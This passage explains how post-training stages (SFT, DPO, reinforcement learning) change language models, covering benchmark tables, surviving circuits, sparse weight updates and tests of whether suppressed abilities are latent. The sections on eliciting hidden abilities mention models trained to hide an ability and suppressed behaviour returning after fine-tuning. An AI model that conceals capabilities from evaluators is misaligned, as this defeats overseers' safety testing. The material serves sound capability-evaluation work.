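The changes in factual recall are harder to explain. DPO raised it by 3.9 points in both models, but most of the DPO data was chat, mathematics, code and exact instructions, which are unlikely to have taught both models so many obscure facts. DPO may instead have made them more willing to attempt an answer or to name several candidates, and RLVR may have partly reversed this. Asking each question many times at every checkpoint would show whether the models could already recall the facts before DPO.

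The developers saw a similar effect when they tested what to include in the SFT mixture. Adding examples of following instructions exactly to a basic set of reasoning examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4. It also raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, from 52.4 to 64.1, but lowered one programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Practice at following instructions teaches a model little about law or chemistry, so the MMLU gain probably came from the model getting better at finishing its reasoning and giving an answer that the scorer could read.

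The table can't show what SFT as a whole added, because the developers used different tests for the base model. Those tests show how much a model can change before post-training. After 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5 in mathematics. A late phase of only 0.1 trillion selected tokens raised this to 59.8, and a further phase that taught the model to handle long documents lowered it to 54.4. Anyone who compared the first of these checkpoints with the finished model would credit post-training with gains that came from late pretraining.

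The effect of a stage also depends on what came before it. More SFT on solutions from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but the model improved when the developers paired the same kind of solution with a poorer one and used DPO to train it to prefer the better of the two. RLVR also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. The DPO column covers only preference training on pairs chosen for a clear difference in quality, so it provides little evidence about training on human tastes.

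Testers also need to know which checkpoint a model started from. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat model began SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so some of its habits may come from the reasoning examples. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how the chat and reasoning models choose between risky options. Their choices already differed after SFT, which suggests SFT may be the main source of the difference.

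### A pipeline with eight stages

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document a longer pipeline from Amazon. They started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, and followed SFT with seven stages of reinforcement learning. They measured each of those seven stages against the checkpoint it started from:

| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
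| Reasoning | Science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Conversations of several turns (Multi-challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Customer service in retail (Tau2-Bench) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
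| Search agent | Finding obscure information (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF with an open reward model | Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF with an open reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Every stage improved the ability it was meant to improve. The apparent loss in mathematics is probably noise, because two runs of AIME 2025 on the same SFT checkpoint differed by 4.6 points. Chang and colleagues took eight samples per problem in those runs, while the Olmo developers took 32, which gives a steadier average.

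Damage to other abilities is harder to detect because no single set of tests covers every stage. The model's creative writing score was 38.6 just before RLHF, while the original developer's post-trained release scored 60.3. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether an earlier stage made the writing worse or whether it was never better in this pipeline. In trial runs, RLHF on an unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, which only tests of abilities the stage did not target could have revealed.

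SFT is missing from the table because Chang and colleagues compared the SFT checkpoint with the original developer's finished release instead of the base model. The checkpoint scored 24 points higher than that release on IFBench and 6 points lower on GPQA. This comparison is useful for choosing a training recipe, but it doesn't measure what SFT added to the base model.

The coding stage shows why it helps to report more than one value of k. Pass@1 rose by 7.3 points, while pass@8 rose by only 2.3, from 85.1% to 87.4%. Dividing pass@1 by pass@8 gives the average success rate on the problems the model solved at least once, which rose from 81% to 87%. By this estimate, about 5 of the 7.3 points came from greater reliability and about 2 from solving additional problems. Eight attempts are too few to show the crossovers that appear at large k, and the model might have solved the additional problems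 before the training if given more attempts.

The coding gain is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best LiveCodeBench score and then reported that same score. Because scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how good its checkpoint is. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting results on another would remove this bias.

### Whether the old mechanism survives

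Scores can't show whether training rebuilt the mechanism behind an ability or only changed how the model uses it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in toy models whose abilities they could control (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023).

In one experiment, researchers pretrained a small transformer to count how often a chosen letter appears in a string, training it mostly on the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could get every training example right by counting the a's and adding one, and that seems to be roughly what it learned. It failed on strings without this pattern. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model counted a's well again and got worse at the new task. A simple classifier could also still read the number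 of a's from the model's internal activations.

Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an intact ability a wrapper. Depending on the training conditions, fine-tuning could do more than add a wrapper, even in toy models. If the model had often counted b's in pretraining, fine-tuning mostly strengthened that ability. In a related experiment, a larger learning rate and data without the shortcut changed which letters the network attended to.

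*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same thing in a real language model, Meta's now outdated Llama-7B. The task lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "the apple is in Box F", and then asks what one box contains. The paper identifies a circuit of 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that performs this task. Some heads find where the box appears in the list, others pass that position along, and a last group uses it to look up the object.

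They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

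Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so the circuit survived. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it, noting that the old circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. But a circuit that had not improved would still have recovered 80% of Goat's accuracy, because Llama-7B already scored 66%. The old heads account for 7 points of Goat's 16-point gain and for 6 points of the gain in FLoat. The researchers also found that the circuits in these two models had grown to 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72, so fine-tuning added to the old mechanism as well as strengthening it.

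These studies used several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. If a classifier can read a piece of information from the activations, the information is there, but the model may not use it. A change in behaviour after removing neurons or heads is stronger evidence. Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B. This improved its answers, which shows that the altered activations helped cause the gain from fine-tuning.

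### Which weights move

Comparing a model's weights before and after training is much easier than finding a circuit, since it needs only the two checkpoints. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for released models of ordinary size in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that 68.5–96% of the weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, compared with only 6–15% during SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model left 86% of the weights unchanged.

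The changed weights were spread about evenly over nearly all layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, changing only these weights and freezing the rest, they got almost exactly the same models. In another experiment, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

They attribute the sparse changes mainly to the training data. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text it was already likely to write, which requires less adjustment than imitating someone else's text. SFT on filtered samples of a model's own responses also changed few weights, which supports this explanation. The KL penalty made little difference.

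Rounding may also be part of the reason some weights look untouched. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller changes can disappear when the developer saves the model. Reinforcement learning tends to make small updates. In Rufus-Air, the peak learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for the reasoning stage.

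Training can change a model's behaviour a lot while changing only a small share of its weights. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model differed from its SFT version in only 4.8% of its weights, but that is more than 3 billion weights. The experiments with randomly chosen parameters showed that training a few thousand weights can be enough to bring out an ability.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured where SFT has its largest effects. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they calculated a similarity score that equals 1 if the layer represents the relationships between inputs in the same way before and after training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 in the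 last layer. The attention weights also changed most in the top layers.

Changes near the output fit the finding that post-training mostly shifts stylistic tokens, but the layers that change most may not be the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the middle layers, the model scored 37.5% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, compared with 28% when they applied it to all layers. Training only the top or bottom fifth gave worse results. They suggest that new information combines with old information in the middle layers but overwrites it in the top layers. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment covers only one kind of task.

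### Whether there is a neutral core

Post-training changes the base model itself, as Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate filter to remove. The base model was not neutral to begin with, because its training data already reflected particular norms and omissions.

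Lin is right about the weights, since SFT changes most of them and even the sparse changes from reinforcement learning reach almost every layer. But a mechanism can keep working after its weights change, as the circuit in Llama-7B did. Post-training can therefore alter the whole network and still leave many abilities intact.

The two views differ more in what they predict. If post-training only ever added wrappers, the right prompt or a little further training should restore any missing ability. This doesn't always work. The version of InstructGPT trained without the pretraining mix stayed well below GPT-3 in reading and translation, even with worked examples in the prompt. Jain and colleagues' results also come from toy models and small learning rates, so they are weak evidence that a large model keeps every ability through heavy post-training.

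Lin recommends treating fine-tuning as substantial training and checking afterwards for lost abilities and changed values. Many products also run separate filters that block or replace a model's responses. These filters can be removed without retraining, so a tester who wants to know what training did should compare the models from before and after with the same filters, or with none.

### Trying to bring a behaviour back

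When a behaviour seems to have disappeared, the tester still needs to find out whether it is latent or absent. The easiest test is to try better prompts, which can include worked examples, ask for intermediate steps, or present the task as a document to continue. The tester should put equal effort into prompting both checkpoints, but not necessarily use the same prompt, since a prompt that works well for a chat model may work badly for its base model. As with choosing checkpoints, the tester should pick the prompt on one set of problems and report the score on another.

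Tools can make a larger difference. Lin cites a test in which giving GPT-4 search results improved its accuracy on questions about recent facts by 32.6–49.0%. GeneGPT, a system that connected OpenAI's Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on genetics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Both results are old, but they show that a product built on a model can score far higher than the model alone.

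A tool can also supply the ability itself. If a model answers correctly only after looking up the answer in a database, it had the ability to use the database but not the knowledge. This distinction matters when finding out what training did to the weights, but much less when assessing the risks of a product, because users will have the tools.

Repeated sampling adds to the effect of a better prompt. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts with a plain prompt and 20% with a better one (the numbers are invented). If attempts are independent and a program can check the answers, a user who makes ten attempts with the better prompt will get at least one right answer 89% of the time. An evaluator who makes one attempt per problem with the plain prompt would report 5%. If the evaluation is meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous, this underestimate makes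 the model look safer than it is.

How people work with a model also affects how much it helps them. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then combined their views. The doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. An evaluator who tested only the first arrangement would have concluded that GPT-4 hardly helped doctors.

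### Relearning as a test

Light fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so as a test for latent abilities it needs a control. Jain and colleagues provided one using small language models that write simple stories. They pretrained some models on stories that included plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The control model never saw a twist in pretraining. They then trained all of the models to write twists and measured how quickly they learned:

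| Model | Stories with a twist before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Trained to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to avoid twists, other learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |

Before relearning, all three models wrote twists equally rarely, so their behaviour didn't show that two of them had once had the ability. After 3,000 steps, all three wrote twists about equally often. Only the speed of learning distinguished the two models with the latent ability from the control model, which had never had it. A tester who looked only at the final score would have wrongly concluded that the control model had the ability from the start.

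The individual percentages are unreliable. Nearly all the figures Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories. The overall pattern is more convincing, because all six models they trained to avoid twists were ahead of the control after 30 steps.

The ideal control is a base model that never learned the ability because its pretraining data was filtered, but testers of commercial models rarely have one. Instead, they can invent a skill of similar difficulty, such as applying an arbitrary set of spelling rules, and compare how many examples the model needs to learn that skill and the ability being tested. Matching the difficulty is partly guesswork, so only a large difference is persuasive.

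Evaluators also need to test the elicitation method. If it fails to reveal an ability in a model trained to hide it, its failure on another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Evaluators who report that an ability is missing should give the number of prompts, attempts and training examples they used.

Suppressed behaviour can return after further training, even training with an unrelated purpose, so developers should repeat their safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds that customers carry out.

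### What each observation supports

| Observation | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The score changes by less than repeated runs differ | None until the tester takes more samples |
| A knowledge score changes after training that contained few relevant facts | The model's answer format or its willingness to answer probably changed |
| The score falls with a plain prompt but recovers with worked examples | Training changed the default, and the ability is latent |
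| The score stays low with good prompts, many attempts and light fine-tuning | Training weakened or removed the ability, as far as those methods can show |
| Pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large k | The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve |
| Pass@k also rises at large k, and guessing can't explain it | The model can now solve problems that were out of reach with that number of attempts |
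| Few weights changed | The updates were sparse or very small, and behaviour may still have changed a lot |
| A classifier can read the information, but the model doesn't act on it | The information is present, and the ability may be latent |
| The old circuit still does most of the task on its own | The mechanism survived, though other parts may account for much of the gain |
| The model relearns the behaviour much faster than a control | The behaviour was latent |
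| The model learns the behaviour no faster than a control | The behaviour was probably absent |
| The behaviour changes only when tools, filters or the system prompt change | The difference comes from the product and not from the training |
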